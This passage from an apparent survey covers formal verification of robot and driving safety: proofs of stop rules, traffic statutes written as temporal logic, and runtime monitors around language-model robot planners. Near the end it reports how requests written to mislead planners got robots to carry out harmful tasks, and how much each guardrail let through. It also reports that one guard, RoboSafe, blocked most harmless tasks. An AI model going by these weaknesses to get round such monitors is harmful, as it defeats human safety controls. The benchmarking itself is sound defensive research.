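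The monitor reports the broken assumption, but to prevent the crash the car also needs a fail-safe response, such as a warning or a safe stop, and somebody has to show that the response works. The report would still be valuable in a recorder because it would show investigators exactly when the proof stopped applying. A maker could not rely on the proof to defend what the car did after that point.

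Engineers also have to trust the monitor itself. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language* (2026) proves its own monitor correct and notes that most runtime verification tools in use have no such proof.

### Proofs on larger robots

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, applied these methods to a four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear waste stores. Ordinary, unproven software steers the robot. A separate BDI agent watches the laser scanner and has a single rule: if an obstacle is within five centimetres, send the stop signal and add the belief "stopped". With AJPF, the team proved

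□( B(too close) → ◇B(stopped) )

where the diamond means "eventually". Whenever the agent believes that it is too close to something, it will eventually believe that it has stopped.

This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the agent adds the belief "stopped" after sending the signal, without checking the wheels. A robot with a cut wire would satisfy the formula while it drove into a barrel. The robot was also originally required to stop "immediately", but AJPF can't express time limits, so the team settled for "eventually". The delay matters because, at half a metre a second, the robot covers five centimetres in a tenth of a second.

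The rule "if Rose falls, an alarm eventually goes out" has the same flaw, because an alarm a week later would satisfy it. A better formula for the inspection robot would use the wheel sensors to determine whether it has stopped, and would include a deadline. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge the timing problem and cite earlier work that checked real-time properties with a different method.

Their second proof covers the program that lets the agent override the steering software. They wrote its logic in Dafny, a language in which the programmer states what each piece of code must guarantee and a tool tries to prove it for all inputs. The proof shows that after a stop request, the program replaces every speed command with zero, and that otherwise it passes commands on unchanged. Dafny checks all commands together rather than one by one, so it avoids the growth in cases that AJPF could not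 handle. But the robot runs a Python version, which the team translated into Dafny by hand, and a mistake in the translation could go unnoticed.

The team also moved obstacles into the real robot's way, and the robot stopped every time it detected one within the threshold. This test is better evidence of the robot's physical behavior than either proof is, although the paper doesn't report the number of trials. The agent was clearly necessary, because in simulation it intervened repeatedly even after the team had adjusted the steering software to keep away from obstacles.

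The agent and the steering software share one laser scanner and one computer. Benjumea and colleagues rightly say that a final version should separate the two. At present, one dirty scanner could blind both. They also note that stopping is not always safe, for example beside a hazard.

For more complex robots, researchers verify different parts with different methods. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) used AJPF for the decision-making agent of a simulated Mars rover, Dafny for the agent's interface with its surroundings, and a third method for the programs that carry out its actions. It then used these models to decide what runtime monitors should watch. This is a sensible way around the limits of any one tool, but researchers must still show that the parts work together.

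Other researchers have changed the logic to better suit legal and ethical rules. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes work by Ghosh and Smith, who label actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and apply model checking to a drone example. Those labels are closer to the way laws are written than Asimov's ranking is.

### When a rule is only partly true

All these proofs need facts that are either true or false. A condition like "within 1.5 metres" fits that requirement better than "seriously ill". *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, such as 0.8 true. Its example is a care robot whose patient refuses medicine. The robot uses the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition to estimate the risk of physical harm. It accepts the refusal if the risk is low, tries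 again later if the risk is medium, and tries again at once if the risk is high.

They turned the rules into a Petri net, a diagram that shows which rules can trigger which others. They checked it for four kinds of fault (missing rules, contradictions, loops and duplicates) and found none.

They then compared the rules with a reference set of the kind experts would supply, and found that the robot ignored the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. Rules can therefore be formally complete and consistent but still omit something a nurse would ask about first.

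After adding the missing factor, they ran two tests. In the first, the illness was severe to degree 0.9 and the patient's mental condition bad to degree 0.8. The rule takes the smaller number and multiplies it by the confidence that its authors have in the rule:

min(0.9, 0.8) × 0.9 = 0.72

The first test passed because "high risk" was more than 0.70 true, as the reference set required. In the second test, "try again later" also had to be more than 0.70 true, but it reached 0.64, so the test failed.

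The patient's details can't have caused that failure. The conclusion depends on two rules in a row, each with a confidence of 0.8, so the paper's formula caps its confidence at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, even if every input is completely true. For the inputs in the test, the formula gives 0.51, but the published figure leaves out the second multiplication. Someone has to change either the confidence numbers or the expected answer, and logic alone can't determine which. Dyoub and Lisi had built only the part that estimates risk, so nobody has tested the full system on a robot.

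### Proofs written by AI

Formal proof requires a lot of expert labour, which AI is beginning to reduce. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a ten-step process in which language models write code, suggest intermediate facts for the proof, construct the proof and interpret Dafny's error messages. People review the work and Dafny checks the proof, so the reader need not trust the model's reasoning. The process produced checked proofs for more than thirty algorithms, including a notoriously intricate test of how well a network stays connected when points are removed.

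Those were algorithms, not robot controllers, but a ranking rule like the one from 2019 is much simpler than many of them. A Dafny proof that covers any number of tasks, and includes the comparison code that the AJPF verification assumed was correct, looks quite feasible. It would remove the three-day wait and catch a reversed sign, provided that someone had first correctly specified what the comparison should do. But if a language model proved that the inspection robot eventually believes it has stopped, the proof would not show that its wheels had stopped turning.

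## Traffic law as formulas, tested on driving data

The laboratory robots with proven decision rules follow Asimov's laws or a single rule about stopping, but a self-driving car has to obey statutes written for people. Researchers have translated parts of those statutes into temporal logic. They can then check thousands of recorded human drives against the formulas and count the violations, which nobody can do with Asimov's laws. The duty to keep a safe distance is the best example because many groups have worked on it.

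### From statute to formula

Section 4(1) of the StVO, Germany's road traffic regulation, requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. The duty applies "as a rule", which allows exceptions. Before a computer can check compliance, someone must specify which vehicle counts as "ahead", how many metres are enough and what the exceptions are.

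In 2020, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, answered these questions in four steps:

1. They collected the legal sources: the StVO, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (a 1968 treaty behind many national codes), court decisions and advice from lawyers.
2. They restated the duty in specific but ordinary language. A car must keep a safe distance from every vehicle ahead in its lane. If another vehicle cuts in, the car has a fixed time, which they set at three seconds, to restore the gap. Lawyers can check this version without reading any logic.
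3. They defined each term as something a computer can calculate. One vehicle is in front of another, for instance, if its rear bumper is beyond the other's front bumper.
4. They combined the terms into a formula.

With the names simplified, the formula is

□( same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬(cut in during the last 3 s) → gap > d )

where the box again means "always". The safe distance d is

d = v²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f) + v·t

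The first term is the distance the car needs to stop from its speed v, and the second is the distance the vehicle ahead needs to stop from its speed v_f. The third is how far the car travels in the reaction time t, before its brakes act. Maierhofer and colleagues set the car's deceleration b at 10 m/s², the vehicle ahead's deceleration b_f at 10.5 m/s² and the reaction time at 0.3 seconds.

The exception for when another vehicle cuts in is a sensible reading of "as a rule", but it is too broad. For three seconds the formula requires nothing of the car, so the car could pass the check without slowing down until the last moment, whereas a careful driver would start to drop back at once.

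### Pass, fail or score

Suppose a recorder took these readings, which are invented, from a car on a motorway:

| Time | Own speed | Speed ahead | Gap | Safe distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 15 m | 11.1 m | +3.9 m |
| 1 s | 30 m/s | 28 m/s | 14 m | 16.7 m | −2.7 m |
| 2 s | 28 m/s | 28 m/s | 13 m | 10.3 m | +2.7 m |

The car fails because "always" requires every reading to pass. *ScenicRules* (2026) tests driving software with signal temporal logic, a graded version that keeps the margin by which each reading passes or fails. This version scores the whole drive by its worst margin, here −2.7 metres. A third method is to count the share of readings that fail, here one in three.

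A court would learn more from the graded score than from a simple "fail", which doesn't distinguish a brief shortfall from a minute of tailgating at five metres. But the graded score doesn't show how long the violation lasted. A car that was 2.7 metres too close for an hour would get the same score as this one, so an investigator needs both the worst margin and the length of time the margin was below zero.

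Rizaldi and Althoff began to formalise the Vienna Convention in 2015, in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*. They wanted to check the rules against data from a car's black box, including the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. They argued that a car which provably kept every rule could not be responsible for a collision. That goes too far, because a driver can keep every specific rule and still be careless.

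### A formula for reasonable care

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at Intel's driving-technology company Mobileye, started from that broader duty. Negligence law requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A driver who had to allow for anything others might do could never leave the car park, so they interpret "reasonable" as a set of limits on what a driver must expect from other people. They call the result Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

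For a car that follows another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_own) − v_f²/(2·b_front)

or zero if the result is negative. The terms are:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b_own is the least the rear car will brake afterwards.
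- b_front is the most the front car might brake.

Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and braking ahead of 8 m/s². Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 m

RSS also specifies what to do when the gap becomes too short. After the response time, the rear car must brake at a rate of at least b_own until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which does this never hits the one in front. The gap must become too short before any collision, and at that moment the rear car still has just enough room to stop. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed with a theorem prover that the model is safe along the lane and optimal.

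The proof doesn't hold if the vehicle in front decelerates at more than b_front. For example, a lorry that hits a stationary vehicle stops far more abruptly than any brakes could stop it, so the car behind would no longer be guaranteed to stop in time.

### What the distance costs in traffic

Under RSS, a 5-metre car travelling at 20 m/s takes up 45.4 metres of road, including the gap ahead, so a lane can carry about 1,590 vehicles an hour. With a one-second gap, each car takes up 25 metres and the lane can carry 2,880 vehicles an hour. These figures assume identical cars that all keep exactly the minimum distance, so they are useful for comparison but not as a forecast.

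Capacity is lost because the rule protects against the worst case that the constants allow. If the front car braked at 8 m/s², a car following one second behind would hit it at about 13 m/s (46 km/h).

Most of the cost comes from the assumptions about braking:

| Change to the example | Safe distance | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| Response time of 1 s instead of 0.5 s | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
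| Own braking of 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 22.0 m | 2,670 |
| No limit on how hard the front car brakes | 65.4 m | 1,020 |

The last row treats every car ahead as already stopped, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the constants, with different values for human and robot drivers and for wet or icy roads. They are right, because a maker that chose its own b_front would be choosing how much risk its passengers and the people ahead bear.

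The constants matter more than the logic. All the distances below are attempts to say how far behind is far enough when both cars travel at 100 km/h:

| Source | Main assumptions | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rizaldi and Althoff | both cars brake equally hard at the same instant | anything above 0 m |
| Maierhofer and colleagues | 0.3 s reaction, almost equal braking | 10 m |
| German rule of thumb | half the speedometer reading, in metres | 50 m |
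| RSS with the constants above | 0.5 s response, own braking half as strong | 69 m |

Rizaldi and Althoff acknowledge that their version leaves out reaction time. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses the RSS distance to define dangerous traffic scenarios, but notes that its formulas would also work with other measures, such as the time left before a collision. Constants that reproduce the German rule of thumb seem better for a legal limit than guesses about brakes, because German drivers already know the rule.

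### How often people keep the rules

Maierhofer and colleagues tested their formulas on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, used the INTERACTION recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China and assumed a reaction time of one second. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) measured how far drivers deviated from each rule across 14.3 million data points. *SinD 2.0* (2026) applied rules about signals, lanes and crossings to drone recordings of junctions in several Chinese cities.

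| Study | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maierhofer and colleagues | safe distance | 37% of vehicles broke it |
| Maierhofer and colleagues | speed limit | 22% of vehicles broke it |
| Maierhofer and colleagues | all eight rules tested | 63% of vehicles broke at least one |
| Esterle and colleagues | safe distance | broken 8% of the time in Germany, 4% in China |
| Esterle and colleagues | safe gap to the car behind when changing lane | about one lane change in four broke it |
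| *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* | safe distance | just over half of drivers kept it strictly |
| *SinD 2.0* | red lights, motor vehicles | 18% violation rate at the worst site |

The 37% is the share of vehicles that were too close at any point in a recording of several seconds, whereas the 8% is a share of time, so the two figures do not conflict. The 37% is still striking because the formula is so lenient. *No driver, No Regulation?* (2022), which checked recorded traffic against Chinese law, gives the example of a car travelling at 70 km/h 8.12 metres behind another, far closer than that law allows. If both cars were going at the same speed, the formula of Maierhofer and colleagues would require only 6.8 metres, and the car would pass.

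Their results also show that most drivers who broke the distance rule did not break the speed limit. The shares of vehicles that broke each rule add up to 65%, and 63% broke at least one, so at most 2% broke more than one. This may be partly because the speed rule includes an 80 km/h cap for lorries, so a lorry doing 85 on an open road counts as speeding.

Driving data can reveal errors in the formulas as well as violations by drivers. Esterle and colleagues treat a violation rate near 100% as a probable sign of a faulty formula, and their recordings helped them find errors in their own definitions. The same test would catch an error in the 2015 paper by Rizaldi and Althoff, whose rule on keeping to the right has an "or" where their explanation requires an "and". As printed, the rule classifies every ordinary car that overtakes as breaking the law.

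A smaller error in the same paper would be harder to spot. In the distance formula, the front car can roll backwards after it has stopped. If the rear car is doing 30 m/s, the front car 20 m/s and both brake at 8 m/s², the formula gives a minimum distance of 37.5 metres when 31.3 would be enough. This only makes a planner more cautious, but in a dispute over fault it would put the blame on a driver who had left 35 metres and, on the formula's own assumptions, could have stopped in time.

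All the vehicles in the highD test complied with the rules on stopping, reversing and making way for emergency vehicles, but none of them stopped, reversed or met a traffic jam. The results show that the three formulas raise no false alarms in flowing traffic, but they don't show whether the formulas would detect a violation.

### Plans with a lawful way out

The same rules can restrain a car before it acts. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, put a safety layer between the software that plans a car's path and the controls that carry it out. In every planning cycle, the layer does the following:

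1. It works out every place that each nearby road user could reach in the next few seconds, assuming that they keep certain traffic rules, such as not driving into oncoming lanes.
2. It takes the first part of the path the planner wants and adds an emergency ending that brings the car to a safe state.
3. It checks that the space the car might occupy, allowing for sensor and steering errors, never overlaps the space that anyone else could reach.
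4. If the path passes, the car drives it. If no new path passes, the car follows the emergency ending that passed in the previous cycle.

If a road user breaks one of the assumed rules, the layer drops that assumption for that person. The car keeps the latest emergency plan in separate memory so it can carry out the plan if the main computer fails. A recorder that stored these plans would let an investigator check whether the car had a safe way out and took it.

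The calculations took 16 milliseconds in a motorway scene and 14 in a city scene, on an ordinary 1.4 GHz processor. A car at motorway speed moves less than half a metre in that time. This makes the method far more practical than the 2019 ethical layer, which made about one decision a second. However, two scenes are too few to establish the longest time the calculations might take.

In the city scene, a pedestrian suddenly crossed against a red light and the emergency plan avoided a collision. But the layer assumed that pedestrians speed up or slow down at no more than 0.6 m/s². A child breaking into a run can speed up much faster than that, so the guarantee would not cover the child.

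In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), Pek, Manzinger and colleagues called their goal "legal safety", meaning that a car never causes an accident as long as everyone else obeys traffic rules. In tests on critical scenes from recorded city traffic, the car drove only safe paths even when its planner knew nothing about other road users. The researchers claim the guarantee holds in arbitrary urban traffic. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, Benjamin Heydecker, a professor of transport studies at University College London, described it more narrowly, as covering "certain specified road and traffic environments".

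The guarantee's value depends on how well other people behave. At one Tianjin site, *SinD 2.0* recorded a red-light violation rate of 42% among bicycles and other non-motorised vehicles. A car that assumes cyclists will stop there would be within its rights but would still hit some of them. If it assumes nothing about what they will do, the area they might reach quickly grows to fill the junction, and the car has to wait.

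### What lawful plans cost in progress

Matthias Althoff, one of the researchers, said in a 2020 press release from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) that the safety layer did not reduce driving performance in simulations. That may be true with well-chosen settings, but the settings matter a lot. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that a gentler emergency stop takes longer, so the car has to allow for more possible actions by other road users and becomes too cautious. The paper uses 4 m/s² braking as a compromise. From 50 km/h, that stops a car in 24 metres and 3.5 seconds, while a more comfortable 2 m/s² would take 48 metres and 7 seconds.

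Newer planners try to lose less progress when a plan breaks a rule. Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, present a method that determines whether and how the car can repair the plan, which takes less computing time than starting again. They report that the method runs in real time, in simulators and on a real vehicle. Ma and Yu (2023), in *Legal Decision-making for Highway Automated Driving*, added a compliance layer for Chinese traffic law to a motorway planner. Overall compliance rose from 13.85% to 84.46%, and "active" violations, presumably those that result from the car's own decisions, fell to zero.

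Obeying a rule is also only part of driving well. On *TrafficSignBench* (2026), a driving model trained on sign rules obeyed the sign in 96.6% of simulated trips, but it both obeyed the sign and drove successfully in only 71.9%. For one sign, it complied in every trip but collided in 37.5% of them. A regulator who looked only at compliance would approve this model. Obedience alone doesn't explain the low success rate, though, because the failures were concentrated on difficult maps.

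Training on formal rules helps most when a rule depends only on the car itself. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) tested a learned driving model on the UK Highway Code. On icy roads, the model kept to a safe speed in 43.6% of cases before this training and in all cases afterwards. It kept a safe following distance in 75% to 87% of cases, and training added only two to four percentage points. Following distance also depends on the driver ahead, which may be why it improved less.

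### Words that resist definition

The safe-distance rule is comparatively easy to formalize because the distance follows mostly from physics. Other rules contain words with no obvious measurement. German law forbids driving so slowly "without good reason" that the car impedes traffic, and it allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed. Esterle and colleagues found a court ruling that set the speed difference at 10 km/h for lorries, and they applied it to cars because they had nothing better. They found no legal source for a number that an automated car could use to identify "dense traffic", so they defined it as eight or more vehicles within 20 metres.

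Even the meaning of "overtaking" was unclear. Some engineers had defined it as changing lane, passing and returning, but a German court had held in 1968 that passing is enough. A car built on the engineers' definition could pass on the right without registering that it had overtaken. The obvious remedy is to ask lawyers, and Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues wrote *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* with legal scholars. They observe that traffic rules rarely contain the detail an engineer would expect. The problem isn't limited to Germany. Prakken (2017), in *On the problem of making autonomous vehicles conform to traffic law*, examined Dutch traffic law for vagueness, exceptions and conflicts between rules.

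Engineers sometimes formalise only the part of a rule that is easier to express as a formula. The Vienna Convention allows braking only for safety reasons and requires brake lights. Rizaldi and Althoff found "safety reasons" too abstract, so their formula checks only the brake lights. A car with working brake lights that braked hard on an empty motorway for no reason would pass, and a report that it had "complied with the braking rule" would mislead a court.

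### Rules that conflict

German law gives traffic on a motorway's main carriageway the right of way, but it also requires drivers to let others merge in turn where a lane ends. Esterle and colleagues found that the two rules contradict each other, because the law does not make the second an exception to the first. Courts often split the blame after merging cars collide, but that does not settle in advance whether a car should yield.

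*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) described how the company nuTonomy handled conflicts between rules in its self-driving cars. A rulebook gives each possible path a violation score on every rule, where zero means full compliance, and ranks the rules by importance. If the ranking is complete, lower-ranked rules only break ties, as in the 2019 ethical layer. In the paper's example, a car must either hit an obstacle or cross a double white line. It crosses the line because avoiding collisions ranks higher.

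*Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) gives a more everyday example of conflicting rules. A car can't stop at a stop sign without breaking a rule on minimum speed, so the stop sign has to rank higher. Aptiv, which owned nuTonomy, makes its public case for this approach in *reaching safety at scale may involve some rule breaking*. The case is convincing when a car has to cross a double line to avoid an obstacle, since it would make no sense to obey the road marking and crash.

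Ranking still leaves someone to decide how to measure a violation. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, Censi and colleagues suggest either the time spent above the limit or that time multiplied by the greatest excess. Compare a car that does 50 km/h for ten seconds with one that does 90 km/h for two:

| Measure | 50 km/h for 10 s | 90 km/h for 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Time above the limit | 10 | 2 |
| Time × greatest excess | 50 | 90 |

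By the first measure, the car should prefer the burst at 90. Few people would agree, and a reader who saw only the ranking would not know which measure the car used.

Rules of equal rank raise a similar problem. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares paths by their worst score among the equal rules, so a path whose worst score is 0.1 beats one whose worst score is 0.4. This works only if 0.1 is equally bad on every rule, so someone has to decide how many seconds of speeding equal half a metre of lost clearance. *ScenicRules* instead adds up a weight for each broken rule. A path that causes a collision and passes too close on the right scores 2³ + 2⁰ = 9. If each rank has one rule, the 8 for a collision outweighs the three lesser rules combined, which total 7. But this total ignores how badly each rule is broken, so a scrape counts as much as a fatal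 crash.

The ranking by fault is the most troubling part of the rulebook approach. Censi and colleagues rank collisions that would be the car's fault as worse than those a third party causes. In their example, the car hits an object in its lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle, which seems right. But if the object is a person who stepped out without looking, and the only alternative is to hit an empty parked car, the same ranking would make the car hit the person, unless a rule about harm to people ranked above both. They do propose such a rule, which measures the collision energy transferred to human bodies. Where it ranks could decide whether someone dies, and liability law alone is a bad guide to where it should rank.

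Ranking the rules also cannot make up for wrong information about the car's surroundings. A rule against moving with someone under the car, whatever its rank, would not have helped the woman whom the Cruise taxi dragged, because the software had not detected that she was there.

### Who should choose the numbers

Somebody has to turn "sufficient" into metres, because an automated car needs a specific number to control its braking. Engineers know what sensors and brakes can do, and their formulas are open to challenge in a way that a driver's private judgement isn't. Maierhofer and colleagues add that traffic rules are vague partly because courts must decide cases with little evidence, whereas automated cars record the scene and can apply precise rules. Formalising a law can also improve it, as the contradiction over merging shows.

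However, engineers who choose a number are often making law. The Vienna Convention exempts priority vehicles, such as ambulances, from every rule except the duty to avoid damage. Rizaldi and Althoff exempted them only from keeping right, because they thought wider exemptions could cause collisions. They may well be correct, but they overrode the treaty. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. Companies also have an interest in these choices. A maker that sets the safe distance at 10 metres gets a faster car and, if courts accept the formula, fewer findings of fault.

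The engineers mostly do not want the final say. Censi and colleagues would ideally like national regulations to set the priorities after public debate, though their method lets developers settle whatever the regulations leave open. The best arrangement is for engineers to draft the formulas, regulators to set and publish the constants and rankings, and courts to be free to find that a car that satisfied the formulas was still driven carelessly. Makers should also log which constants each software version used. Otherwise an investigator could replay a crash perfectly and still not know what distance the car was programmed to keep.

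A shared public version would also spare each company from interpreting every traffic code alone. In 2020 and 2021, FHWA, the US highway agency, drafted a plan for a database of traffic laws that automated cars could read, with state and local authorities taking part. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses language models to derive the requirements for a given traffic scene directly from the legal text, which could make such a database much cheaper to build. But no program can check that a formula matches what the legislature meant. Lawyers would still have to read the plain-language version of every rule, and someone would have to test the formulas on recorded traffic to find the ones that count every overtaking driver as breaking the law.

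## Rule checkers around learned robot controllers, and the capability they cost

A model checker took about three days to verify a rule that ranks three tasks. Many newer robots plan with a large language model, or use a vision-language-action (VLA) network to turn camera images and a request directly into movements. These models have billions of learned parameters, too many for a model checker to verify.

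These controllers need checking. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) scored VLA networks on simulated tasks against safety rules written in signal temporal logic. Fifteen of the networks completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks but broke a rule in 18% to 28% of runs, for example by pressing too hard or disturbing other objects. On a set of kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke at least one rule.

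The usual approach is to leave the network unverified and put a small, checkable monitor between it and the motors. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The network proposes actions and the monitor allows or blocks them, much as Arkin's governor did for armed robots.

### From a written rule to a blocked plan

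RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, presented, monitors robots that plan with a language model. Its designers gave it three rules in English: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. They also gave it a list of the robot's commands, such as `goto`. Suppose a robot in a flat has mapped a wet floor in the hall (an invented example). RoboGuard then works like this:

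1. A second language model reads the rules and the robot's map of places and objects. It never sees the user's request, so the user can't talk it out of a rule.
2. The second model reasons through each rule and writes it as a temporal logic formula about the robot's commands. The rule on hazardous areas becomes □¬goto(hall), or "never go to the hall".
3. Ordinary software joins the formulas with "and" and converts them into an automaton, a diagram of states in which each command is an arrow from one state to the next.
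4. The planner proposes to go to the kitchen, then the hall, then the bedroom. The software follows these commands through the automaton. The first leaves it in a safe state, and the second takes it to a failed state that it cannot leave.
5. If the last state is safe, the robot carries out the plan. Otherwise, the software returns the safety formulas in place of the plan.

Ravichandran and colleagues describe the result as a plan that follows the original as closely as safety permits. Their published algorithm is cruder, because it returns either the whole plan or the formulas alone. A formula such as "Never go to the hall" doesn't specify what the robot should do instead, so the robot can obey it by standing still. If the robot was on its way to check on Rose after her fall, standing still would be the same failure as before.

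The result provably satisfies the formulas, whatever the planner proposes. The failures came from the second language model, which wrote the formulas and is outside the scope of the proof. In some tests, it had to recognise that a hammer on the map could be a weapon as well as a tool.

The team tested RoboGuard with a planner based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. The harmful tasks included blocking an emergency exit and colliding with a person.

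| Test | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks carried out, plain requests, simulation | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmful tasks carried out, requests written to mislead the planner, simulation | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| The same on a wheeled robot, 35 requests | 100% | 0% |
| Harmless tasks completed, simulation and real robot | 100% | 100% |

The reduction in harm is impressive, but the result for harmless tasks is weak evidence because the real robot attempted only ten of them. A guard that wrongly stopped a quarter of harmless plans would still allow all ten about one time in eighteen (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056).

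One trial on the real robot shows how much RoboGuard depends on the map. The researchers told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map showed nobody at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. When the mapping software added a person, RoboGuard wrote a new formula and blocked the approach. If the software had missed that person, as Cruise's software lost track of the woman under its taxi, RoboGuard would not have written a formula to protect them.

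### A harder test

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, put RoboGuard and five other guards around the same simulated household robot. They used 300 harmless tasks and 300 harmful ones, and rewrote the harmful ones in several ways to mislead the planner. These are the results with DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, as the planner:

| Guard | How it judges | Harmful tasks that did harm | Harmless tasks stopped |
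|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 41.9% | |
| AgentSpec | fixed rules for each action | 31.6% | 3.7% |
| MADRA | language models debate the request | 24.6% | 5.7% |
| RoboGuard | formulas for the whole plan | 23.7% | 3.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | trained classifier reads the request | 17.7% | 2.7% |
| EMBGuard | trained classifier reads the request | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| RoboSafe | model-written checks on each action | 15.1% | 74.9% |

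RoboSafe prevented the most harm, largely by stopping harmless tasks along with harmful ones. The robot completed 20.7% of its harmless tasks with RoboSafe and 61.9% with no guard. With GPT-4o as the planner, RoboSafe stopped 91% of harmless tasks. Llama Guard looks like the best tradeoff in the table, since it allowed about as much harm as EMBGuard and stopped far fewer harmless tasks.

RoboGuard did much worse on the household tests than in its own paper, possibly in part because its three rules mostly concern people and places. The household tests include fires, electric shocks and poisoning, where the danger comes from what the robot does with an object.

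The RoboGuard figures are also inconsistent. Wang and colleagues report that it never intervened in 92.7% of the harmful runs. Even if it had prevented harm in all of the other 7.3%, the harm rate would have fallen only from 41.9% to 34.6%, but they measured 23.7%. They attribute the improvement to RoboGuard sending bad plans back to the planner for another try, but that is itself an intervention. Perhaps they didn't count repaired plans as interventions, or something else in the guarded set-up made the robot fail more often. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement comes from the rules.

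Giving the two classifiers a camera image as well as text made them worse at stopping harm. When EMBGuard checked plans, adding the image raised the harm rate from 18.2% to 27.3% and cut the share of harmless tasks stopped from 26.8% to 18.1%. The image seems to have made EMBGuard less likely to stop any task, harmful or harmless. An engineer could probably have made the same trade-off by changing a threshold.

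The guards also differ in speed. In the GPT-4o tests, RoboGuard took 7.6 seconds on a harmless task and RoboSafe took 22.8 seconds, while the classifiers took less than one second and AgentSpec almost no time.

### Filters that correct movements

A plan can obey every rule about where to go and still send the robot's forearm into a glass. Another kind of monitor therefore corrects individual movements. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built one called AEGIS for robot arms that a VLA network controls. A vision-language model names the object most likely to be in the way, and software encloses that object and the robot's gripper in two ellipsoids. If h is the gap between them, the filter picks the command closest to the network's own that satisfies

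dh/dt ≥ −10h

With a gap of 5 centimetres, the gripper can approach at no more than 50 centimetres a second. At 1 centimetre, the limit is 10 centimetres a second, and at zero the gripper can't move any closer. Engineers call h, the function that measures this gap, a control barrier function. If the network's command is within the limit, the filter passes it on unchanged.

Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, extended the method to the wrist and forearm and tracked the object as it moved. Both filters cut collisions sharply:

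| Test | Collisions, filter off | Collisions, filter on | Tasks completed, off | Tasks completed, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, simulated arm | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Agarwal's filter, simulated arm | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Agarwal's filter, real arm, 16 runs each | 11 runs | 3 runs | 13 runs | 11 runs |

In the simulations, a "collision" means the object moved more than a millimetre, so some collisions were slight. On the real arm, chance alone would produce such a large difference in contacts only about once in ninety experiments. The difference in completed tasks could easily be due to chance.

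AEGIS raised the completion rate because, without the filter, the arm often knocked obstacles into its own path. On the longest tasks, however, completion fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that dodging an obstacle can take the arm to positions the network rarely saw in training, where the arm moves erratically, and longer tasks give it more chances to end up in such positions.

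Agarwal's results show that a completion rate alone can obscure both the benefit and the drawback of a filter. In the tests with stationary objects, the arm completed the task in 60.0% of runs without a filter and 61.6% with a version of the filter that lacked tracking. But the unfiltered arm finished many tasks by pushing things aside. With the filter, the share of runs that finished the task without disturbing the object rose from 15.1% to 52.9%, while the share that left the object undisturbed but didn't finish the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%.

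Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will never hit the obstacle if the software identifies the obstacle correctly and the ellipsoids fully enclose both. The simulated arm still collided in 31.1% of runs. They attribute this mainly to perception errors, and partly to AEGIS not covering the whole arm.

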